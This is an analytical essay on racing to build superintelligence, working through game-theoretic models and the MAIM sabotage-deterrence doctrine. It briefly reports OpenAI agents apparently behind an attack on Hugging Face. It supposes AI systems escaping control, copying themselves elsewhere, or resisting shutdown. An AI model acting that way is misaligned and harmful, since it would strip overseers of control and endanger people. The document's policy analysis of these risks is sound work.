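Many people who accept the dangers still say that somebody will build superintelligence, so a careful country should build it before a careless one does. *Against racing to AGI* denies that any rival is certain to race whatever happens, though it leaves open what a country should do if one were. Whether China races depends partly on whether the United States does, so a country that races because it expects a race may cause one. In 2025, governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, and developers gave many models away. Rendall and colleagues add that the American government has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which a government in an all-out race would be unlikely to do. This evidence is stronger for China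 than for the United States, where winning the AI race has been official policy since 2025.

A careful country would not be safe just because it built superintelligence first. If the careless rival finished its own system six months later, that system could still escape. The winner would have to stop the rival's project or build something that could contain the rival's AI after an escape. Stopping a determined nuclear power by force would take a decisive advantage, which Fearon thinks is unlikely. A supporter of racing therefore can't easily use this objection while agreeing with Fearon that the prize is modest.

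Even so, the objection is serious, and the opponents of racing partly concede it. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that if AGI promised a decisive advantage and governments could not agree to cooperate, racing would be one of the few ways left to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman also expect a state to race if it believes that others will. They treat the contest as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and they recommend an agreement that each side can check rather than a halt by one country alone.

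### Whether control will prove manageable

Supporters of a race can also argue that researchers will solve the problem of control during the race. In their view, safety researchers need the most advanced systems, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI development would slow safety research too.

*Against racing to AGI* replies that faster development leaves less time at each stage. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation before a more capable one replaces it. A supporter of racing could answer that AI assistants will do most of the research by then and get more done in less time. They may, but developers in a close race would have a strong reason to use most of those assistants to make the next system more capable.

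Much safety research is also useful only if developers who find that a system is dangerous feel able to stop or delay it. OpenAI kept testing after the alert that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. It eventually shut its agents down, but that is little evidence that developers could shut down a system that is far more capable than they are and might try to keep running.

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that speed could make the world safer. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell how far their rivals have got and may misjudge them, and that a faster race would shorten it. Her argument depends on governments being able to see one another's progress, and she accepts that a state hoping to get ahead may prefer secrecy. The argument also addresses only misunderstandings between states. A quick and open race could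 reduce those and still leave too little time to make the AI safe.

If control does prove easy, builders could prevent a superintelligence from defeating them, and only the risks of war and concentrated power would remain. The risk of concentrated power might get worse, because a superintelligence that always obeyed would be far more useful to a would-be dictator than one that ignored orders.

### Which premises the conclusion needs

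How many premises the argument needs depends on what "self-defeating" means. If it means only that a state which wins the race may not be safe, the argument needs two premises, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that there is a real chance of losing control of it. It then needs no premises about the speed of progress or the effects of racing.

A stronger reading is that a state would be safer if it didn't race. This also requires the danger added by racing to outweigh the danger of a rival winning, and the premises don't establish which is greater. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a government could rationally build superintelligence despite a risk to all humanity, if it thought a rival's victory was more likely than a loss of control. They avoid this conclusion only by offering a third option, in which neither side builds it. The stronger reading therefore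 depends heavily on whether each country could trust the other to hold back.

The argument also depends on their premise that states are rational and well informed. They think the danger of a race is so great that leaders who understood it might need little outside enforcement to keep an agreement. But Trump publicly dismissed the warnings in September 2026. If leaders believe in the benefits of winning but not in the risk that the AI escapes control, the race is just as dangerous, but they have much less reason to negotiate an end to it.

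## What game theory says about racing under a risk of escape

A state's decision to race or hold back depends heavily on how much worse an escape would be than losing. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance that the system will escape. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will. They count an escape and a Chinese victory as equally bad, because a state that cares above all about its own survival would treat either as the worst case. Building lowers the chance of the worst case from 20 percent to 10, so the United States builds, although this puts all of humanity at risk.

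The answer changes if losing is bad but an escape is much worse. Suppose American leaders think that losing to a China in control of its AI would be one fifth as bad as an escape, and that a Chinese system would have the same 10 percent chance of escaping. If an escape costs 1, building has an expected cost of 0.10. The expected cost of abstaining is

0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.056,

so the United States now does better by holding back.

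The United States would go back to building if its leaders thought losing was more than about 44 percent as bad as an escape, or if they still thought it was one-fifth as bad but put the chance of China building above about 36 percent. Nobody can measure either quantity. How bad losing would be is partly a value judgement, and whether China builds depends partly on what it expects the United States to do. The example also leaves out the benefits of winning and assumes that an American system would stop China from building one.

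### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Game theory studies choices that depend on each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races.

The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows how a higher risk of escape turns the first game into the second. If neither side builds, nothing changes. If one side builds, it wins unless its system escapes, which is a disaster for both. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system finished affects the outcome. The two tables below use invented payoffs of 10 for winning, −10 for losing and −90 for an escape. The first number in each cell is the American payoff.

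With a 5 percent chance of escape, the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

With a 20 percent chance of escape, it is a trust dilemma:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **US races** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

In the first table, the United States gains 5 by racing if China holds back. If China races, the United States loses 4.5 by racing and 14 by holding back. In the second table, the United States loses 10 by racing if China holds back, so it would rather hold back too. But if China races, the United States still loses less by racing.

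If W is the value of winning and D the damage from an escape, racing alone is no longer worthwhile when the chance of escape exceeds W / (W + D). This threshold is 10 percent if an escape is nine times as bad as winning is good, 1 percent if 99 times as bad, and 50 percent if equally bad. The harm from losing doesn't affect the threshold, since a side that races alone can't lose to a rival.

Losing does affect how far each side must trust the other. In the second table, the United States should hold back only if it is more than 44 percent sure that China will. If the chance of escape were 11 percent, just past the switching point, the United States would have to be about 90 percent sure. An agreement would be possible in theory, but a little suspicion could end it.

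Katzke and Futerman give their own payoff table for the trust dilemma. Each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, one state gets 2 and the other gets 0. The table fits their argument only if the first number in each cell is the column player's payoff, so that a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 0. By convention, however, the first number is the row player's payoff. Read that way, a state facing a defector gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperation is best whatever the other state does and there is no dilemma.

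With that correction, a state should cooperate if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. Katzke and Futerman argue that checks on an agreement could therefore be far from perfect. The one-in-nine threshold depends on setting the value of mutual cooperation at 10. If the value were 3, each state would need to be more than 50 percent sure that the other would cooperate.

### Cutting corners to finish first

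Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In the model, several teams compete, and each chooses how careful to be. Being careful slows a team down, but the more careful the winner is, the lower the chance of a disaster.

Hostility can make a team more willing to risk disaster. Suppose two equal teams each have a 50 percent chance of winning if both are fully careful, and one could raise its chance to 80 percent by accepting a 15 percent risk that its win ends in disaster. A safe win is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0. If losing is also worth 0, taking the risk raises the team's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.68. If the teams are friendlier, and a safe win by the other is worth 0.7 to the loser, full care yields 0.85 and taking the risk yields 0.82, so the team stays careful.

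Enmity between teams therefore makes a disaster more likely. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that having more teams, or knowing too much about a rival's progress, can increase the danger. The second finding counts against Sarah Kreps's argument that a fast race would be safer if governments could see their rivals' progress. In this model a disaster is never worse than total defeat by a hated rival, so it leaves out the main reason to hold back in the forum post's version.

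Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, point out that the 2016 model does not explain why the players invest in the race. In their own model, two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI, but the other still gains something from adopting the technology, so the race is not winner-takes-all.

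The result depends on whether the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived downside of going faster. If it does, both countries are likely to accelerate, although both might be better off slowing down together. If the downside is greater, cooperation becomes more stable, but the countries may still accelerate. Fear of an escape can therefore make restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Because the model treats AGI as certain to arrive, it covers how fast countries build it and cannot be used to judge whether they should build it at all.

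*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, models the competition between the United States and China as a series of games. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma played once, cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each side's best choice is to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the competition worse.

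The effect of repetition is surprising, because players who expect to meet again can often sustain cooperation by threatening to punish cheating later. One possible explanation is that a breakthrough could end the game, leaving the loser unable to retaliate. The outlook improves only when Root adds dangers that build up over time, including misalignment. These dangers could give both countries a reason to cooperate to prevent the spread of AGI.

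### When a moratorium serves each side's interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow for the possibility that an escape is worse than defeat, and ask how much worse it must be before a moratorium on superintelligence is in each state's own interest. The article had not been peer reviewed when it appeared in May 2026, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. But they publish their formulas, so anyone can test how much the result depends on their assumptions.

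Each of two states either races or pauses. The winner's system has a 15 percent chance of escaping if the winner raced, and no chance if it paused. A safe win is worth 1 and, in the most hostile version of the game, a safe loss is worth 0. An escape harms each state by C, so C = 3 means that the harm is three times as large as the benefit of a safe win.

When the two states are equally capable and fairly sure of what it takes to build superintelligence, racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 percent. If both pause, each can expect 0.5. A state that races alone can expect

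0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C),

which falls below 0.5 when C exceeds about 1.6. Above that level, a state that expects its rival to pause should pause too.

Pausing achieves much less if the rival is racing. It cuts the state's own chance of winning from 50 to about 18 percent, but lowers the chance of an escape only from 15 to about 12 percent, because the rival will probably win with its riskier system. Pausing alone is therefore worthwhile only if C exceeds about 8.9. Both states race if C is below 1.6, they face a trust dilemma if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does.

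A lead makes the leading state more willing to pause and the trailing state less willing. Suppose the leader would win 90 percent of the time if both made the same choice, and C is 2. The leader does best to pause whatever its rival does. The trailing state does best to race, which raises its chance of winning from 10 to about 33 percent, with a 5 percent chance of an escape. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion". With a gap this large, the trailing state would agree to a pause only if C exceeded about 3.7. This weakens the case that a large American lead would make the world safer, unless the leader can stop its rival by other means.

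Less hostility makes a pause easier, and so does less certainty about what superintelligence requires. If a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the thresholds for equal rivals fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the states remain hostile but are less certain, the thresholds fall instead to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then raises the chance of winning by less.

Two features of the model may make a moratorium look more attractive than it is. First, a paused state can still win. If both states pause, one of them gets superintelligence with no risk of escape, whereas under a real moratorium nobody would have it. Suppose both states valued a world without superintelligence at 0.5, the same as an even chance of a safe win. Breaking the moratorium would then guarantee finishing first, and C would have to exceed about 2.3, instead of 1.6, to discourage this.

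The second feature, which matters more, is that the model ties the speed a state gains by racing to the risk it takes, so a state that accepts only a small risk gains only a little speed. Somebody who thinks escapes are very unlikely would reject that link. If racing still raised the chance of winning to 82 percent but carried only a 1 percent risk of escape, C would have to exceed about 38 before a state would join its rival in pausing. The 15 percent figure is the authors' judgment, based on surveys in which many AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disastrous outcome.

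They also argue that the perceived harm of an escape is growing, which would bring a moratorium closer. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments began setting up in 2023. This shows growing concern, but not that leaders consider an escape 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI based on the same research, the researchers accept that the major powers still seem to think the benefits of racing outweigh the harms.

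### Racing even when the expected result is a loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that fear of a catastrophe will not stop rivals from deploying AGI, however terrible it would be. His model covers the end of a race, when each side could deploy a system. The first to do so is the leader and the other is the follower. V is the value of a system that stays under control, I is the cost of building it, and π is the chance that it stays under control. D is the damage that each side suffers if it doesn't. In a winner-takes-all race, the two can expect

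leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected damage is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels out of the comparison. The state deploys as soon as πV exceeds I, however large the damage D is.

For example, if π is 0.9, V is 50, I is 10 and D is 1,000, the leader can expect to lose 65 and the follower 100. A rational state therefore deploys first, although it expects to be much worse off than if AGI had never existed. If it ignored its rival, it would wait until V exceeded about 122, but because it fears coming second, it deploys once V exceeds about 11.

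Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If D rises to 10,000, the lower limit stays at 11 and the upper limit rises to about 1,122, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which states deploy at an expected loss. (Tan's printed proof of this contains a reversed sign, but the result is correct.)

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that decides against a first strike normally survives, so it loses nothing by waiting. If π is now the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, then with the same figures the strike must be worth more than 122 to justify launching it, and this threshold rises with the damage of a nuclear war. As in the earlier arithmetic of assurance, harm deters only those who can avoid it by behaving well, and a follower in Tan's race can't avoid an escape by holding back.

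The cancellation is exact only if both sides' systems are equally safe. Suppose a state thinks its own system has a 90 percent chance of staying under control and its rival's only 80 percent. Deploying first then also prevents an expected loss of 100 from the riskier system. With the other figures unchanged, the state would deploy even if the system were worth nothing to it. Tan calls this incentive the saviour premium. Because of it, the people most afraid of an escape may race hardest if they trust themselves more than their rivals. A state that thought its rival was more careful would instead have a reason to wait.

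Tan considers two ways to close the suicide region. One is to share the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 48 percent of the value of AGI before states waited as long as their joint interest requires. The other is to make whoever deploys an uncertified system forfeit a deposit. For the same result, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of global ruin, which Tan accepts is impossible, although a smaller one would still help. It would also be difficult to make superpowers pay any deposit, since there is no authority above them. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) builds on Tan's model with a voluntary scheme that would use the gains from the race to speed up safety research.

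Tan also predicts that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", will not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. Events in 2026 fit this only partly. Trump did not change course after that summer's break-ins. Anthropic did delay its next model, although delaying a training run is easier than giving up the last chance to win.

### Why the two models disagree

In Roussel and colleagues' model, states pause if an escape would do enough harm, whereas in Tan's the amount of harm doesn't affect when they deploy. The models differ mainly in what happens when a state waits. In Roussel and colleagues' model, its rival may pause too, in which case nothing escapes, but in Tan's the rival deploys. Tan says his game begins when the race is already under way, with the opponent's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". He gives the same reason for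 disagreeing with Abraham and colleagues, who model an earlier choice between cooperating and racing.

Most of the disagreement disappears if Tan's example allows for the possibility that the rival also waits. Let r be the chance of that, and suppose that neither side loses anything if both wait. Deploying still has an expected value of −65, but waiting is now worth −100 × (1 − r), which is better if r exceeds 35 percent. If D rises to 10,000, deploying is worth −965 and waiting −1,000 × (1 − r), so the state should wait if r exceeds 3.5 percent. A worse catastrophe now strengthens the case for waiting, as Roussel and colleagues would expect.

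Their own model's result is close to Tan's if the rival is certain to race. A unilateral pause then reduces the chance of an escape by only about three percentage points, so the harm from an escape has to be very large to justify pausing.

Tan's assumption may suit a crisis in which both sides have a system ready and each expects the other to use it within days. It describes 2026 poorly, because neither government had superintelligence to deploy and a state that waited a month would not clearly have lost. The other model fits 2026 better, although it allows only one choice and so leaves out the option to pause now and reconsider later. If each model is roughly right about the stage it describes, rivals have a much better chance of stopping early in a race than in its last weeks.

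### What the models leave out

These models barely account for leaders who misjudge the situation. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states know C, and suggest that later work should allow for different beliefs.

One leader who underestimates the danger can be enough to start a race. Suppose C is 5 for two equal rivals, so that both would pause if each trusted the other. If one leader believes that C is only 1, he races whatever his rival does. The other leader knows that C is 5, but she does better to race if he does, because 5 is below 8.9.

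States can misjudge their rivals' progress too. Rendall and colleagues expect governments to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power. If two equal rivals each believed they were far behind, with only a 10 percent chance of winning, both would race at C = 3, a value at which they could pause if they knew they were equal. Roussel and colleagues expect uncertainty about who is ahead to make a moratorium easier. That may be right for states that know they are uncertain, but it doesn't apply to states that are confident in a wrong estimate.

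The models also treat a country as having one set of interests. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that American presidents face an election every four years, which gives them reasons to care about the short term. A president might expect voters to punish him for falling behind China, and expect any escape to happen after he has left office. His personal C could then be much lower than his country's. Winning may also be worth more to him, since superintelligence would give whoever controlled it enormous power at home. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that a leader might hope for medical advances that would greatly extend his life.

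None of the two-country games treats companies as separate players. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct the firms and can always speed up by moving resources away from reducing risk. In autumn 2026, however, two of the leading companies wanted a slower pace than their government did. A government that wanted to pause might also be unable to make its companies do so. Tan says that his cancellation result holds for any number of players, while Roussel and colleagues expect more players to make a moratorium harder.

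Simple arithmetic supports the expectation that more players make a moratorium harder. In the trust dilemma with a 20 percent chance of escape, a state should hold back only if it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will too. If it faces five independent developers, each 90 percent likely to hold back, the chance that all five do so is about 59 percent. With ten developers, it is about 35 percent. If the state treats the developers as a single rival, it should hold back against five and race against ten, even though each developer is just as likely to hold back in both cases.

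Most of these models also stop when the first system appears, so a losing side's system can never escape. The forum post's author notes in a comment that relaxing this assumption can make holding back the best choice whatever the rival does. Suppose both sides race and finish, and each system has an independent 20 percent chance of escaping. The chance that at least one escapes is then 36 percent, which lowers the value to the United States of racing against a racing rival from −18 to −32.4. Holding back is still worth −26, so it is now the better choice even if China races. This reverses the usual advice, but only if the winner can't stop the loser from finishing, which someone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage would dispute.

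## Deterring the building of superintelligence by threatening sabotage

In most models of an AI race, a state can only race or hold back, but a state that fears a rival's progress could also sabotage the rival's project. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no great power would allow a rival to turn a lead in AI into dominance. They thought the threat of sabotage could discourage states from trying, and called this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

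The threat is meant to deter states from building superintelligence, not from using it. States could go on developing most kinds of AI, but rivals might attack a project that seemed likely to put one state in charge of the rest. The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Hendrycks's example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. Hendrycks expected a recursion to take months, long enough for rivals to notice it and interfere.

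A state would start with espionage. It could then secretly degrade the rival's training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and after that bomb data centres or the power stations that supply them. Finally, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down before the next. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, adds hiring criminals to cut cables, assassinating leading researchers and using tactical nuclear weapons. Its last step is a nuclear explosion high above a country, which would produce an electromagnetic pulse that destroys electronics across much of a continent.

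Hendrycks and his co-authors think states would have to work to keep this arrangement stable. Rivals would need to tell each other which projects they would not tolerate and how they might respond. They would avoid fortifying data centres and build them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also have to learn to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that run consumer services. Inspections, perhaps with the help of AI, could eventually supplement spying.

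### A threat that must be carried out early

Mutual assured destruction relies on retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM a state has to act before its rival builds superintelligence, because a rival that already had it might be able to prevent the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call this preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They therefore reject the objection that MAIM lacks a secure second strike. They also say that the saboteur doesn't have to be identified, since an anonymous attack can ruin a training run too.

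The comparison with Iran is useful but limited, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, makes the more basic objection that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace between the superpowers depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike, whereas MAIM makes readiness to strike first a permanent policy. A country with missiles in submarines can wait, because they will be just as useful next month, but a chance to sabotage an AI project may disappear when the project succeeds, which gives the saboteur a reason to hurry.

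MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, since it is meant to make the project's owner expect failure. But a state may think it has little to lose by trying. Suppose a project costs 10 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. If sabotage has an 80 percent chance of destroying it, the expected return is 20, so the state still gains 10 on average. Sabotage would have to work more than 90 percent of the time for the state to expect a loss.

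In 2025, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, similarly objected that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. MIRI concludes that the threat would probably have to include further harm, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. In the example, any extra harm above 10 would be enough if it were certain. But threatening such harm is deterrence by punishment, which carries a much greater danger of a wider war.

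Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threatening sabotage is useful even against a rival who won't stop. The rival would have to spend money protecting its data centres, and might avoid an intelligence recursion if it knew that one was especially likely to provoke an attack. If it refused all talks, it would reveal hostile intentions. This is a reasonable argument that threats can slow a determined rival, but in making it they concede that deterrence has failed against that rival. They don't expect this to happen often, because they doubt that any state would continue once it understood the response it faced.

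### A reason to sabotage a friendly project

The possibility of escape strengthens the motive for sabotage. In the original argument, a rival with superintelligence can dominate everyone else if it keeps control and endangers everyone, including itself, if it doesn't. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even the allies of a state attempting an intelligence recursion would have good reason to worry, since the process would have very little human oversight. Delaney thinks an escaped American superintelligence would be no better for China than one that America used to dominate it.

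Suppose an attack would do the attacker 50 units of harm, counting the risk of war, and has a 60 percent chance of stopping the project. A state that trusted both the builder's intentions and its engineers would have no reason to attack. If it trusted the builder's intentions but saw a 10 percent chance that the AI would escape and do it 1,000 units of harm, its expected harm would be 100. An attack would prevent 60 of that on average, more than the 50 it would cause. The builder can believe the threat because carrying it out is in the threatening state's interest. The French doubted American promises during the Cold War because keeping them would not have been in America's interest.

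The same calculation makes assurance harder, because a builder's promise never to use its AI against anyone does nothing to prevent an escape. To satisfy a frightened rival, the builder would have to stop or show that it could control the system, which nobody yet knows how to certify. The rival would have to give some assurance too. If China sabotaged American projects while continuing its own, the danger of an escape would remain and the United States would probably retaliate. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack, it would also accept limits on its own work in exchange for an American slowdown.

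A builder who is confident of control may wrongly conclude that his rival's threat to attack is a bluff. If he puts the chance of an escape at 1 percent, he will calculate that an attack would spare the rival a loss of only 6 while causing it a loss of 50. The rival, who believes the chance is 10 percent, then attacks, though neither side has lied or acted irrationally. Trump's dismissal of the warnings in September 2026 suggests that his government might also dismiss a threat based on them. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on, which is another reason Washington might not believe the next one.

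### Seeing the moment to strike

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that states will often misjudge each other's progress. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but progress also depends on better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data. Arnold's example is R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It needed much less money and hardware than leading American models and surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations.

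A state could therefore miss a real bid for superintelligence or attack a harmless project. Suppose one large project in twenty is a real bid, and an intelligence agency raises the alarm over 90 percent of the real bids and 10 percent of the harmless projects. Only about a third of its alarms would be correct. If the state waited for a second, independent alarm before acting, about 81 percent of the projects it acted against would be real bids, but it would miss more real bids and might act too late.

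The risk of being late puts pressure on leaders to attack first. Arnold describes leaders who do this because they think the other side will attack if it believes they are close to superintelligence. Each side can also make the other's task harder with secrecy and false information. Spying on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets to overtake it.

Analysts disagree about how much time a state would have. MIRI thinks a recursion could plausibly move too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years, and that inspections could help states agree on earlier red lines if this one proved too late. MIRI answers that states can't use the threat of sabotage to win inspections if they need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. They would have to threaten something else, and a government that let inspectors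 in under such pressure might not show them everything.

A risk of escape makes observation even harder. A spy judging the danger of being dominated needs to know how capable a system is, but one judging the danger of an escape also needs to know whether the developers can control it, which they may not know themselves. After Hugging Face announced the attack in July 2026, OpenAI took days to find evidence that its own agents were responsible. A foreign intelligence service could hardly count on doing better, although a large project would be easier to find than a few misbehaving agents.

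The critics also doubt that anyone could draw a clear line for when to attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a country can approach superintelligence in steps that each look too small to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. For example, a company might let AI systems do a little more of its research each month without announcing that people had stopped directing it.

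Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney similarly argues that NATO can discourage Russian pilots from entering its airspace without specifying exactly when it would shoot them down.

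The reply is right about vague threats in general, but a pilot knows when he is crossing a border, whereas the developers of an AI system might not know when its research has become independent of them. A vague threat could make cautious developers stop well short of the line, but it would do less to restrain those who wanted to believe they hadn't crossed it.

### Whether an attack would work, and who would dare

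Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy to damage. The most advanced need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Many laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting all of this would take time and money that a developer in a race would rather spend on AI.

MIRI doubts that damaging a project would be enough to defeat it. Developers monitor training closely and keep earlier copies of their models, so they could go back to one from before the sabotage. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. An attack on AI hardware would have to spread through different types of machines run by different organisations before anyone switched them off. Abecassis reports that in two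 series of war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects. Development slowed but did not stop in any of the games he had seen, which he acknowledges were few.

Missiles could do more damage, but Mazarr and his colleagues argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. That makes the most destructive threats hard to believe. Even a smaller attack might provoke retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

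Defenders and critics of MAIM thus both rely on much the same American threat. If it is clear and believable enough to protect the power grid, it may also protect American data centres from sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja can answer that a state facing domination would accept more risk than one that merely wanted to damage a rival's grid. But the state would have to be nearly certain that it faced domination, which again depends on how well it can observe its rival's AI development.

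Assuming that the United States is ahead, Delaney roughly estimates the chance that each step of the argument holds. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If they did, he gives a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three steps hold.

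His figures also imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). On his estimates, this dangerous confrontation is two-thirds as likely as a settlement. The numbers are personal judgements, and small changes to them matter a lot. Raising all three to 80 percent would double the chance of a settlement to 51 percent.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from any race to superintelligence. They say states would spy on each other, make mistakes and consider attacking even if nobody had proposed a doctrine. They propose making attacks more predictable by discussing them in advance. This reply is strong if states would otherwise drift into preventive war, but weaker if most leaders have no plans to attack, because a public doctrine could then give them the idea.

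### How fear of sabotage could lead to an escape

A state that takes the threat of sabotage seriously might still build superintelligence, but move the work underground, spread it over many small sites or try to finish before anyone attacks. Mazarr and his colleagues observed that whoever finished first could probably block the other side's attack. The threat would then give states a reason to hurry, and safety testing would leave the project open to attack for longer. If sabotage had a 5 percent chance of destroying a finished but unreleased system each month, six months of testing would add about a 26 percent chance of losing it. Developers working in secret would also be less willing to admit outside testers, who might find a problem the developers had missed.

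Sabotage could also damage the controls, as in Rehman's example of false data fed to a military AI. Delaney mentions that China might hide malicious code in an American model, or claim to have done so, which would stop the United States from trusting the model with military work. A careful government would have engineers check the model before using it, but one that feared losing within weeks might use it unchecked.

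Some of the advice for keeping MAIM stable carries a similar risk. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should not want companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to see what is happening and interfere. Weaker security would also make a model easier to steal, and could make it easier for the model to escape, since some of the barriers against intruders also help to contain it. Hendrycks and his co-authors want projects to remain vulnerable to other states, but it is hard to do this without also making them vulnerable to other intruders.

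The effect might be reversed if deterrence worked early, because a lasting joint slowdown would give researchers more time for alignment. Delaney thinks forcing a slowdown could be worth some military strikes and some risk of escalation if solving alignment without a long pause is nearly impossible. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy, or that a nuclear war would be almost as bad as an escape, would reach the opposite conclusion.

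In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, particularly when a state can't convincingly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. But they also say that "carefully crafted deterrence measures" might be a safer alternative to racing.

The timing of the threat probably decides which effect is stronger. A threat against a project that is nearly finished gives its owner a reason to hurry. MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power needed to train the most capable models. Factories and large data centres are easier to watch than research, and a rival would not have to judge whether a developer's controls worked. Drawing the line there would delay many of the benefits of AI, including in countries that had no wish to dominate anyone, and states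 would have to accept that delay before they could be sure the danger was real.

### Strikes after an escape

If a state waits for proof that a rival has lost control of its AI, bombing the data centre may no longer help, because the AI may have copied itself elsewhere. Michael Vermeer, a RAND researcher, examines three extreme measures that a state might still take at short notice. It could shut down the global internet, release a specialised AI to hunt the escaped one, or destroy electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. *How to kill a rogue AI*, a news article on his paper, describes all three as having a mixed chance of success.

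The pulse is also the last step on Delaney's ladder, where it is meant to stop a project before it succeeds. He thinks a few such explosions could set AI development back by years. After an AI escaped, the explosions would have to reach every copy that mattered, including any in countries the attacker was not in conflict with. They would also wreck the power grids and communications that people needed to deal with the emergency. A state that expected its last resort to be this bad would have more reason to attack early, on weaker evidence.

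### Whether governments follow this logic

Neither the United States nor China appears to have adopted MAIM as policy. Mazarr reports that American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead. By most accounts, Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. That view fits the willingness of Chinese companies to give their models away, which would be strange if China expected to lose its independence to the first superintelligence.

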